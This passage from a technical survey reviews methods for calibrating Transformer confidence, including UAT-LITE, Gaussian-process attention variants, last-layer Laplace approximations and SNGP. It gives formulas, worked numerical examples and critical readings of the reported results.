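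If the factor in step 3 is 0.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the attention weights become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The default method therefore makes an uncertain token spread its attention more evenly. Hossain and colleagues describe it as reducing the influence of uncertain tokens, but that would require a factor based on the token receiving the attention. They tested such a version, which had the lowest ECE on two of three tasks but sharply reduced accuracy on the third. Even this version can increase attention to an uncertain token, because halving a score of −2 raises it to −1.

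The uncertainty score is probably a poor measure of what the model has learned, because dropout noise does not shrink with more training data. Multiplying all the embeddings by the same number should hardly change which tokens rank as most uncertain. When Hossain and colleagues tried this, the rankings before and after correlated at only 0.10 to 0.23, which suggests that much of the score is chance variation between dropout masks.

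UAT-LITE also discards most of the Bayesian correction by averaging the logits instead of the probabilities.

The table gives the average ECE of BERT-base on three tasks: MNLI, SST-2 and deciding whether a SQuAD 2.0 question is answerable.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.107 |
| UAT-LITE, ten passes | 0.096 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.089 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.089 |
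| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.038 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 |

UAT-LITE reduced the average ECE by 10%, although the abstract gives about 20%. Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes had a lower ECE on every task. A control with UAT-LITE's higher dropout rates but no attention adjustment had an average ECE of 0.116, so the adjustment may offset some of the harm from the extra noise. However, that control may have used only five passes.

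The ablation on SQuAD 2.0 is more favorable. Adjusting attention alone reduced the ECE by 21%, while dropout in the embeddings alone raised it by 3%. But the results for this task are inconsistent. UAT-LITE reduced BERT-base's ECE from 0.187 to 0.165 in the main results and from 0.130 to 0.062 in a comparison of different models. In a comparison of model sizes, it made the largest version of BERT 13% worse calibrated.

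Hossain and colleagues recommend combining UAT-LITE with temperature scaling, especially under distribution shift. But the combination had a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone on only one of four shifted datasets. On that dataset, HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shallow cues to judge whether one sentence implies another, it reduced the ECE from 0.228 to 0.191. UAT-LITE took 1,427 milliseconds for a batch of 32 inputs, compared with 63 for one ordinary pass. Temperature scaling added less than one millisecond.

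### Where to look and what to answer

A distribution over the attention weights represents uncertainty about which tokens to attend to, which can differ from uncertainty about the answer. A language model asked for an obscure person's birthday may attend to the right name in every sample of the weights and still not have learned the date. If it has learned to answer such questions confidently, sampling the attention weights does not correct its overconfidence.

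The values and later layers can also keep variation in the attention weights from changing the confidence much. In the three-token example, the output was 2.06 with ordinary attention and 1.76 in the random draw. If the last layer multiplies this output by 4 to get the margin between two classes, the confidences are 0.9997 and 0.999. Averaging the two barely lowers the confidence, even if training has inflated the last layer's weights and the right answer is much less certain. If all three tokens had the same value, the attention weights would not affect the output.

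*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives the usual attention weights as a posterior over which token to use as a source. The match is exact if all keys have the same length, the prior gives every source equal probability, and the variance in the model is $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the keys differ in length, the prior must cancel the effect of that difference. A Transformer with this posterior in every layer can still be overconfident. Each layer averages the values before passing them on, so later layers receive one vector with no record of the uncertainty about its source.

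Drawing attention weights at random preserves some of that uncertainty because each draw passes through all the later layers before the model averages the probabilities. This could help when the answer depends on finding the right evidence in a passage, but it would help less when the evidence is clear and the model can't interpret it.

In the UAT-LITE experiments, token uncertainty scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 on MNLI and 0.17 on SQuAD 2.0 with the mutual information of the model's predictions, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The scores come from dropout in the embeddings, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about random attention weights. A more direct test would check whether predictions vary more between draws of the attention weights when the model is wrong. A distribution over the attention layer's output could also include uncertainty about the values,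 which random attention weights leave out.

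## Treating attention outputs as Gaussian processes

An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of values, just as the mean of a Gaussian process (GP) is a weighted sum of observations. Since 2023, several methods have equated the two sums so that the layer also provides the GP's variance. These output-level methods have improved calibration in small Transformers trained from scratch. However, their variance often measures something narrower than uncertainty about the answer, and applying them to most pretrained models requires substantial retraining.

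### Attention as a Gaussian process mean

Kernel attention, which Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2019, drops the softmax and uses a kernel value as the weight that a query gives to a key. If $K_{QK}$ is the table of these values, the output is

$$F = K_{QK}V.$$

A common choice for images is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$\kappa(q,k)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|q-k\|^2\right),$$

which is 1 when the query and key coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The weights no longer have to add up to 1.

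If the keys, values and queries serve as a GP's training inputs, noisy observations and new inputs, as in the method of Mahfoozi and colleagues, the layer's output has mean and covariance

$$M = K_{QK}(K_{KK}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}V, \qquad \Sigma = K_{QQ}-K_{QK}(K_{KK}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{KQ}.$$

The mean is kernel attention with one extra factor. Take a single key whose value is 3, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1:

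| Distance from query to key | Kernel value | GP mean | GP variance | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.73 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 2.45 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 2.15 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 3 |

Softmax attention over a single key gives that key a weight of 1 however far it is from the query, because the weights must add up to 1. If the key's value is 3, the layer outputs 3 even when the query is nothing like the key. The mean of a Gaussian process instead falls toward 0 as the query moves away from the key, and the variance returns to its prior level.

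The matrix inverse reduces the weight of tokens with repeated keys. For example, two tokens might have the same key, with a kernel value of 0.9 between that key and the query. If both tokens have the value 3, plain kernel attention outputs 5.4, while the GP mean is 2.57. The variance is 0.23, only slightly below the 0.26 for one key. It does not depend on whether the tokens agree, because $V$ does not appear in the formula for $\Sigma$. If the values are 3 and −3, the mean is 0 but the variance is still 0.23.

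### Sparse variational Gaussian processes

To avoid the cubic cost of the inverse, a sparse variational GP replaces the observations with a smaller set of $M$ inducing points. These are locations $Z$ in the input space, with a Gaussian distribution $q(u)=\mathcal{N}(m,S)$ over the function's values $u$ there. The GP prior determines how the rest of the function depends on $u$, so the prediction at new inputs has mean and covariance

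$$K_{\star Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}m \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_{\star\star}-K_{\star Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}(K_{ZZ}-S)K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z\star}.$$

With one inducing point and a prior variance of 1, the variance is $1-\kappa^2(1-S)$. If $S=1$, the variance is 1 everywhere, as in the prior. If $S=0.09$, the variance is 0.26 where the kernel value $\kappa$ is 0.9, the same as after one observation with noise variance 0.1.

Training finds $m$ and $S$, along with the kernel's parameters, by maximizing the ELBO:

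$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(y\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

With 10,000 training points and 100 inducing points, the dominant cost falls from about $10^{12}$ operations to $10^8$.

### SGPA: keys as inducing points

Chen and Li applied this to Transformers in sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), which uses the keys as the inducing points. Each dimension of each head has its own GP, and SGPA defines the corresponding column of values as $K_{KK}^{-1}m$. The mean of the sparse GP is then exactly $K_{QK}V$, the output of kernel attention.

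A covariance must be the same in both directions, but attention usually isn't. Suppose each token is a single number, its query is that number times 1, and its key is that number times 2. The query of token 2 is 2 and the key of token 1 is also 2, so the kernel value is 1. In the other direction, the query of token 1 is 1 and the key of token 2 is 4, so the kernel value is only 0.01. SGPA restores symmetry by using the same projection matrix for queries and keys.

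In self-attention, this makes each token's query identical to its key, and the simplest version of SGPA then loses the benefit of the GP. Because $K_{QK}=K_{KK}=K_{QQ}$, the kernel cancels out of the covariance formula, leaving only $S$. The variance is then whatever the network predicts for $S$, regardless of how similar the tokens are. This version also needs a new covariance table for every input, and its running time grows with the cube of the sequence length $L$. Chen and Li found it significantly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the version they adopted.

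Their solution is to add a set of $M_G$ global keys, which are shared by all inputs. If $G$ stands for these keys, the output has mean and covariance

$$M = K_{QK}V - K_{QG}K_{GG}^{-1}K_{GK}V + K_{QG}V_G,$$

$$\Sigma = K_{QQ}-K_{QG}K_{GG}^{-1}(K_{GG}-S_G)K_{GG}^{-1}K_{GQ}.$$

The first term of the mean is kernel attention over the input's own tokens. The second subtracts the part that the global keys can already represent, and the third adds a learned contribution from those keys. If a query equals a global key, the first two terms cancel and only the third remains.

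The variance depends only on the query and the global keys, so every input can use the same learned covariance $S_G$, and the network can compute the inverse once instead of once per sequence. This reduces the running time for each input from order $L^3$ to order $L^2M_G$. With $L = 1{,}000$ tokens and $M_G = 32$ global keys, that is 32 million operations instead of a billion, ignoring constants.

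Global keys also make the variance more useful. Training fits them to the whole dataset, so a token far from all of them is probably unlike the training data, and its variance returns to the prior level. This argument requires a distance-based kernel, but for text SGPA uses an exponential of the dot product, and the prior variance under that kernel grows with the length of the query vector.

Each SGPA layer passes on a random draw of its output,

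$$F=M+C\epsilon, \qquad CC^\top=\Sigma,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The next layer uses this draw to compute its queries, keys and values, so uncertainty in one layer affects the later ones. A stack of such layers is a sparse form of a deep GP, in which the output of one GP is the input of the next. The feed-forward networks and projection matrices act as parameters of the kernels.

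The training objective extends the ELBO to all layers $l$ and heads $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid F_{\text{last}})\big]-\sum_{l,h}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u_{l,h})\,\|\,p(u_{l,h})\big)\Big].$$

SGPA makes predictions by averaging the probabilities from several passes. Chen and Li report that it is better calibrated than ordinary training, with competitive accuracy. Later methods try to avoid its symmetric kernel, its quadratic complexity, or both.

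### KEP-SVGP: two processes for asymmetric attention

Chen and colleagues keep separate query and key projections in their 2024 method, kernel-eigen pair sparse variational Gaussian processes (KEP-SVGP). It starts from a singular value decomposition of the attention matrix,

$$K = H_e\Lambda H_r^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values and the columns of $H_e$ and $H_r$ are the left and right singular vectors. Although $K$ is asymmetric, both of these products are symmetric and can serve as covariances:

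$$KK^\top = H_e\Lambda^2H_e^\top, \qquad K^\top K = H_r\Lambda^2H_r^\top.$$

Suppose that the first of two tokens has attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad KK^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.42\\0.42&0.82\end{pmatrix},\quad K^\top K=\begin{pmatrix}0.37&0.33\\0.33&0.97\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of $KK^\top$ compares how two tokens attend to others, and each entry of $K^\top K$ compares how two tokens receive attention. KEP-SVGP uses each matrix as the kernel of a sparse GP, then adds or concatenates the two outputs.

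The method uses the singular vectors for the largest $s$ singular values in place of ordinary inducing points. The covariance between the inducing variables is $\Lambda^2$, which is diagonal, so inverting it only takes $s$ divisions. To avoid computing the full decomposition for every input, the network learns projections that approximate the singular vectors, using an extra loss that is zero at the exact solution. The amount of computation grows linearly with sequence length if the method adds the two outputs and quadratically if it concatenates them.

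The drawback of this efficiency is that KEP-SVGP drops the prior variance in directions that the inducing variables don't cover, which an exact sparse GP would keep. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that attention matrices are often close to low rank, so the omitted variance is small. But that variance is also what would restore uncertainty where the chosen singular vectors are uninformative.

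By default, KEP-SVGP replaces only the last attention layer, which performed better than replacing all of them. The table compares KEP-SVGP with ordinary training on two image datasets, IMDB film reviews, and CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

| Dataset | Score, ordinary | Score, KEP-SVGP | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, KEP-SVGP |
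|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.7% | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.8% | 55.0% | 0.310 | 0.174 | 0.278 |
| IMDB | 88.2% | 89.0% | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| CoLA | 26.9 | 30.5 | 0.238 | 0.190 | 0.159 |

KEP-SVGP had better scores and lower ECE than ordinary training on all four datasets, but temperature scaling had lower ECE than KEP-SVGP on three of them. Better accuracy could explain much of KEP-SVGP's better calibration. If the models' average confidence had stayed the same, the accuracy gain alone would account for about half of the reduction in ECE on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on CIFAR-100.

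On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave an NLL of 0.67, while a Gaussian over the last layer's weights reached 0.51 at the same accuracy. A gap that large suggests that the temperature was poorly fitted, so temperature scaling may have done worse here than it should have.

KEP-SVGP's variance differs between inputs, so it could in principle help separate right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling can't do. The measured effect was small. The AUROC for that task rose from 0.862 to 0.872 on CIFAR-10, from 0.823 to 0.832 on IMDB and from 0.646 to 0.652 on CoLA, but fell from 0.820 to 0.817 on CIFAR-100.

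An ensemble of ordinary Transformers was more accurate and better calibrated than a single KEP-SVGP model on the two image datasets and IMDB. An ensemble of KEP-SVGP models was more accurate than the ordinary ensemble on all four datasets and better calibrated on all but IMDB. Chen and colleagues also report good results under distribution shift and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### CGPT: separate processes for queries and keys

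Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, take another route to asymmetric attention. Their Correlated Gaussian Process Transformer (CGPT) starts with one hidden GP, $z_o$, and derives a query process and a key process from it:

$$z_q(x)=\sigma_q\,z_o(xW_q), \qquad z_k(x)=\sigma_k\,z_o(xW_k).$$

The covariance between the query process at $x$ and the key process at $x'$ is $\sigma_q\sigma_k\,\kappa(xW_q,x'W_k)$, which can change when the two tokens swap places. CGPT predicts the query process from noisy observations $Z$ of the key process. It does so in two steps, going through the hidden process at a set of intermediate points $O$:

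$$M=K_{QO}(K_{OO}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{OK}(K_{KK}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Z.$$

Separate projections don't require the intermediate step. Bui and colleagues' definitions imply that the query and key processes are jointly Gaussian, because both are rescaled values of the same GP, although the paper states that they are not. The simpler formula at the start of this section is therefore also valid with separate projections. It treats queries and keys as points in one projected space, where only the kernel has to be symmetric. SGPA needs tied projections because it defines its GP over the token vectors before projection.

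Unlike the other methods, CGPT uses its uncertainty in training rather than in prediction. Each layer passes only its mean to the next, so an input produces one set of probabilities. The uncertainty is part of the training loss, which penalizes parameters that make the attention output improbable under the GP model. This trains the network to have less uncertainty, whereas a Bayesian prediction would lower the confidence on an uncertain input. Any improvement in calibration therefore comes from the trained parameters rather than from averaging predictions.

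The derivation of the penalty splits the joint log probability of the query and key outputs into a separate term for each, which is correct only if the two are independent. In CGPT both depend on the same hidden process, so the penalty leaves out the correlation between them, which the method is named for.

The full method's cost grows with the cube of the sequence length. A sparse version, SCGPT, uses two sets of inducing points to make the cost quadratic. Bui and colleagues trained both on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer Vision Transformer and tested them on distorted images. These are averages over all distortions:

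| Attention | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, tied projections | 59.9% | 2.59 | 0.292 |
| Kernel, separate projections | 60.3% | 2.88 | 0.304 |
| CGPT | 58.6% | 1.52 | 0.192 |
| SCGPT | 61.7% | 1.79 | 0.249 |

CGPT reduced the ECE by about a third compared with kernel attention but was slightly less accurate. Giving kernel attention separate projections did not improve its calibration, so the gain probably came from the penalty rather than from asymmetry. The comparison does not include temperature scaling.

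The paper also reports an ECE of 0.487 for SGPA at 59.7% accuracy, but that figure is doubtful. A model that is overconfident throughout can't have an ECE above its error rate, which is 0.403 here. Mahfoozi and colleagues also later measured an average ECE of 0.161 or less for SGPA at every strength of distortion. CGPT's advantage over kernel attention is therefore better supported than its much larger advantage over SGPA.

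On CoLA's ordinary test sentences, SGPA had the highest correlation, but CGPT was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.236 compared with SGPA's 0.257. On 516 sentences from other sources, CGPT had a higher correlation than SGPA (27.0 versus 22.5) and a lower ECE (0.230 versus 0.271). SCGPT also had a higher correlation than SGPA on these sentences, but its ECE was higher too, at 0.306.

None of these models gave good probabilities on CoLA. On the ordinary test sentences, CGPT had an NLL of 0.77, SGPA 0.84 and SCGPT 2.25, all worse than the 0.69 a model would get by assigning each label a probability of 0.5. The results on the other sentences were similar.

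Modeling asymmetry barely improved the detection of unfamiliar images. SCGPT had an average AUROC of 0.703 across four detection methods and four image sets, compared with 0.701 for both SGPA and kernel attention with separate projections.

### RFF-GPA: random features for long inputs

In October 2026, Mahfoozi and colleagues made the cost linear in sequence length with random Fourier feature Gaussian process attention (RFF-GPA). It relies on the fact that any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference between two points is an average of waves. For the RBF kernel in one dimension,

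$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(x-x')^2\right)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos(\omega(x-x'))\big], \qquad \omega\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The cosine of a difference splits into a part for each point:

$$\cos(\omega(x-x'))=\cos(\omega x)\cos(\omega x')+\sin(\omega x)\sin(\omega x').$$

A layer can therefore draw a fixed set of random frequencies and replace each query or key with its cosines and sines at those frequencies. The suitably scaled dot product of two such feature vectors approximates the kernel value. For two points that are 1 apart, the frequencies 0.3 and 1.2 give an approximation of 0.66, and the exact value is 0.61. Using more frequencies makes the approximation more accurate.

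If $\Phi$ holds the feature vectors of all $L$ tokens, the large kernel table becomes $\Phi\Phi^\top$. An algebraic identity then lets the layer invert an $M \times M$ table instead of an $L \times L$ one, where $M$ is the number of features, so the number of operations grows with $LM^2$. With the 64 features per head used in the classification experiments, a sequence of 4,096 tokens requires about 17 million operations, compared with 69 billion for the full inverse, again ignoring constants.

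The approximation limits what the variance can represent. With 64 features, the approximate GP has only 64 free coefficients, and a long input can determine nearly all of them, so the variance can be small even for a query far from every key. The layer also samples each token's noise independently, which ignores correlations between tokens.

RFF-GPA uses the same projection for queries and keys, as SGPA does. A second version, RFF-CGP, allows separate projections by adding CGPT's hidden process, but its variance formula omits the uncertainty about that process. The formula includes only the uncertainty about the query process that remains when the hidden process is known.

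The omitted part can be most of the total variance. For example, with one query, one hidden point at the same location, one key with a kernel value of 0.1 to both, and noise of 0.1, the formula gives a variance of 0.09, but the full variance is 0.91. The omitted part is largest when no key matches the query, which is when an accurate variance matters most.

### What the variance means

The GP equations are exact, but they describe an artificial dataset. The observations in RFF-GPA are not measurements, as they are in ordinary GP regression, but values $V$ that the network computes from its own token vectors using a matrix trained to improve its answers. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is also a trained parameter and does not represent measurement error.

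CGPT makes this especially clear. Bui and colleagues define the observations as

$$Z=(K_{KK}+\sigma^2I)V,$$

which cancels the inverse in the formula for the mean. The same definition can make the output of any symmetric kernel attention layer equal to a GP mean. That is enough to derive a variance, but it isn't evidence that the layer was performing Bayesian inference.

The observations in RFF-GPA are the tokens in the current input, so its variance measures how well those tokens determine the layer's output at a query, given the learned kernel. The variance does not measure how well the training data determine the answer, and training on ten times as many examples would not automatically narrow it.

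Tied projections restrict it further. Every query in RFF-GPA coincides with its own token's key, so the GP always has an observation at the exact point it is predicting. With an exact kernel and a prior variance of 1, the variance can never exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2},$$

or 0.09 when the noise variance is 0.1. A token unlike all the others has this maximum variance, while each of ten identical tokens has a variance of 0.01. The variance thus mainly shows how isolated a token is within its input. An unfamiliar image made of nearly identical patches would have a low variance throughout, and the model could still misclassify it with high confidence.

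A test by Mahfoozi and colleagues is consistent with this. They added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird, first on the bird and then in the background. Both times, the network still classified the picture as a bird, and the variance rose mainly around the altered patches. This shows that the variance responds to local disturbances, but noise makes patches both unfamiliar and unlike their neighbors, so the test can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of isolation within an image.

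RFF-GPA also departs from variational inference as the other methods use it. It puts a Gaussian prior on the random frequencies and then sets the approximate posterior equal to that prior. The KL divergence between them is zero, which leaves only the expected fit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\Omega)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(Y\mid\Omega,X)}\big[\log p(y\mid Y)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ stands for the frequencies, $Y$ for the attention output and $y$ for the correct label. Training adjusts the mean and variance of the prior to improve the fit. Mahfoozi and colleagues call this empirical Bayes, which means estimating the prior from the data. They chose it because more flexible posteriors usually collapsed back to the prior and made training less stable.

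Without the divergence term, this is ordinary maximum-likelihood training of a network with internal noise. Nothing in the objective keeps the noise from shrinking if less noise fits the labels better. Averaging over the noise may still improve calibration, but the spread of the predictions does not represent a posterior conditioned on the labels.

SGPA has a stronger claim to be Bayesian. Its global covariance $S_G$ belongs to a variational distribution, which training fits to the labels while the KL term keeps it near the prior. But SGPA still learns single values for the kernel parameters, projections and feed-forward weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about them. If training makes the last layer's weights too large, the variance from the attention layers may be too small to correct the resulting overconfidence.

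### The pretraining barrier

Pretrained Transformers learned their query and key matrices for use with a softmax. SGPA replaces the softmax, which changes every attention weight, so the later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. Chen and Li say that existing pretrained models therefore can't be used directly with SGPA. They trained all their models from scratch and lacked the computing power to pretrain one.

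The mismatch has several parts, as the RBF kernel shows:

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|q-k\|^2\right)=e^{q^\top k}\,e^{-\|q\|^2/2}\,e^{-\|k\|^2/2}.$$

If a layer divides each row of kernel values by its sum, the factor that depends only on the query cancels. If the keys also have equal length, their factor cancels too, and the result is the softmax of the dot products. Scaling the kernel can supply the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. But pretrained keys generally differ in length, and the GP methods do not normalize their rows in this way. SGPA and RFF-GPA also merge two projection matrices that differ in a pretrained model. A developer could try to adapt a pretrained model by further training, but this would take much more work than adding a correction to its outputs.

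KEP-SVGP comes closest to avoiding the barrier. It allows separate projections and by default replaces only the last attention layer, so a developer could in principle load pretrained weights into the earlier layers. The new layer could not simply reuse the old layer's value matrix, because it computes its output from learned approximations to the singular vectors. Chen and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their results don't show how well the method would work when starting from pretrained weights.

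CGPT shows that a GP method can start from trained weights if those weights were trained with kernel attention. Bui and colleagues trained their image model for 200 epochs with ordinary kernel attention and separate projections, then continued for 400 epochs with the CGPT loss. A large model pretrained with kernel attention could presumably be trained further in the same way, but most pretrained models use softmax attention.

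Mahfoozi and colleagues describe RFF-GPA as "plug-and-play", but it too replaces the softmax, and they put it in all five layers of their models, which used vectors of length 128. A module that fits into a standard architecture won't necessarily work with the existing weights.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Spectral Kernel Learning for Nonstationary Attention*, move even further from pretrained models. Their method learns a kernel that can depend on where two tokens lie, not only on the difference between them. Each random feature combines two frequencies $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$:

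$$\cos(x\omega_1^\top)+\cos(x\omega_2^\top) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sin(x\omega_1^\top)+\sin(x\omega_2^\top).$$

A normalizing flow, as in Bayesian-LoRA, learns the distribution of these frequency pairs. The method then makes the features positive, because their sum could otherwise come close to zero and destabilize the normalized attention weights. Without this step, accuracy on MNIST fell from 87% to 40%.

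The method replaces the query and key matrices with the learned kernel and fixes the value matrix in advance. It therefore has 40% to 47% fewer trainable parameters than most of the attention methods it was compared with, but it also discards the attention matrices of a pretrained model.

The theorem used to justify removing the projections does not cover this kernel. It assumes that the learned kernels can approximate any continuous similarity function, including asymmetric ones. This kernel is the dot product of two feature vectors, so it is always symmetric and cannot approximate asymmetric functions. Dividing by row sums makes the final attention weights asymmetric, but only by rescaling each row.

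The method slightly outperformed standard attention on several text tasks, with an F1 score of 78.7 against 76.1 on SST-2. But it does not compute a GP variance, and the main results cover accuracy and F1, not calibration. Its symmetric kernel could serve as a GP covariance, so a later method might combine it with RFF-GPA. Mahfoozi and colleagues list more flexible kernels of this type as future work.

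Training from scratch limits how widely the calibration results apply. KEP-SVGP's 55% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is far below the 85% of the Transformers that Ye and colleagues compared. A model that makes so many errors has more overconfidence to correct, so the gains might shrink in a stronger one. The tests of SGPA, KEP-SVGP, CGPT and RFF-GPA described here also don't include text generation, and Chen and Li leave models that generate one token at a time to future work. SNGP avoids the need to train from scratch by keeping softmax attention and putting a GP only in the last layer.

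## Putting the uncertainty in the last layer or in other activations

Putting a distribution over only the last layer's weights takes the least computation in a Transformer. The layers below run once per input and produce a fixed feature vector, so ten draws of the last layer's weights require repeating only that layer's small calculation instead of the full pass. But if the lower layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, any last layer gives both the same confidence. Some newer methods therefore add variance deeper inside the network.

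### Last-layer Laplace and its guarantee

Let $\phi$ be the feature vector and $w$ the last layer's weights in a two-class model, so that the margin is $w^\top\phi$. As in Laplace-LoRA, $w$ has a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights $\mu$, with a covariance $\Sigma$ computed from the curvature of the loss. The margin then has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, and the averaging formula for a Gaussian margin gives the softened confidence. The method needs no retraining. Kristiadi and colleagues used it to classify the CIFAR-10 test images in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for a Laplace approximation over all the layers.

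They also proved that this small change limits confidence far from the data. Instead of tending to 1, as Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks, the confidence tends to a limit no higher than

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where it is smallest. The limit exists because the margin's mean and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the features, so their ratio settles down. Suppose there is one feature, whose weight has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. When the feature is 1, the confidence is 0.78, compared with 0.88 without the Gaussian. When the feature is 10, the two figures are 0.83 and almost exactly 1, and the Gaussian version never rises above 0.832.

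The theorem assumes binary classification, a fixed ReLU feature network, and the approximate averaging formula. It holds for any Gaussian, whether or not it came from Bayes' rule, but the limit is useful only if the Gaussian is wide enough. In the same example with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit differs from 1 by less than a trillionth.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. For a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 97.6%. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. For a classifier of two handwritten digits, confidence on ordinary test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, which is probably far too low, since such classifiers are usually right about 99% of the time. The test favored the method because the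 researchers chose the width of the prior partly to lower confidence on noise images.

The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. On even more extreme noise, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for the ten-class CIFAR-10 model but stayed at 99.9% for the MNIST model. A Laplace approximation over all layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

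The guarantee carries over poorly to Transformers because most of them normalize the final vector, which prevents an unfamiliar input from increasing the variance by producing larger features. The variance increases only if the input's features point in a direction that the training data left uncertain.

### SNGP: measuring distance from the training data

An ordinary last layer bases confidence on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes. An input can be far from that boundary and also far from every training example. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that confidence should also depend on the input's distance from the training data.

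If nothing is known about the right answers outside the training domain, the prediction with the best worst-case Brier score is a mix of the model's prediction and a uniform one. The weight on the model's prediction is the probability that the input belongs to the domain. For example, suppose a chatbot distinguishes 150 kinds of request and gives one of them a probability of 0.98. If there is a 50% chance that the request is of a known kind, the chatbot should lower that probability to about 0.49.

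SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, does not compute this mixture. It approximates the same behavior with a GP as the output layer. If $h$ is the feature vector from the layers below, SNGP works as follows:

1. It computes 1,024 random features, $\Phi=\sqrt{2/1024}\,\cos(Wh+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that never change. As in RFF-GPA, the dot product of two such vectors approximates the RBF kernel.
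2. It computes each logit as $\Phi^\top\beta_k$ and trains the weights $\beta_k$ by ordinary gradient descent, together with the rest of the network.
3. During the last pass through the training data, it computes a Laplace covariance for each class:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top.$$

4. For a new input, it runs the network once, computes each logit's mean and its variance $\Phi^\top\Sigma_k\Phi$, and averages the softmax over draws from these Gaussians.

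An input far from all the training features has a variance of about 1. If 1,000 training examples share the same features and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the variance at those features falls to about 0.01. If the probability is 0.999 instead, the variance falls only to 0.5, because $p(1-p)$ is much smaller.

Variance alone would reduce overconfidence only a little. If two logits each have a variance of 1, a margin of 4 between them gives a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.98. The mean should have a larger effect, since a GP's mean logits return to about zero away from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, describes the goal as a practical baseline rather than a closer approximation to the exact GP posterior.

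The GP measures distance between feature vectors, which helps only if the lower layers preserve distance between inputs. SNGP encourages this with spectral normalization. After each training step, it estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if the result exceeds a limit $c$. In a residual network, each block adds a change $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If moving the input by some distance never moves $g$ by more than $\alpha$ times that distance, with $\alpha$ below 1, then after $L$ blocks

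$$(1-\alpha)^L\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The guarantee can be very weak. With 12 blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, two inputs that are 1 apart may end up between 0.0002 and 130 apart. The proof covers blocks made of a weight matrix and a simple nonlinearity, but not dot-product attention, which has no such bound. Ye and colleagues cite findings that spectral normalization inside self-attention makes training extremely slow.

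Liu and colleagues nevertheless tested SNGP on BERT-base. The model sorted chatbot requests into 150 categories, and the test data included requests that fit none of them. In the table, AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the model's uncertainty separates these requests from the others. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | ECE | NLL | AUPR | Milliseconds per request |
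|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.024 | 3.56 | 0.757 | 10.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.021 | 1.66 | 0.799 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.013 | 1.06 | 0.862 | 84.5 |
| SNGP | 0.014 | 1.22 | 0.880 | 17.4 |

SNGP was nearly as well calibrated as the ensemble and better at detecting unknown requests, and it took about a fifth of the time. The paper says SNGP is as fast as a single ordinary network, but in these timings it was 67% slower than one. The comparison omits temperature scaling. Also, requests of no known kind have no right answer among the 150 options, so the ECE and NLL are hard to compare with those from ordinary tests.

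### Learning the last layer's variance without sampling

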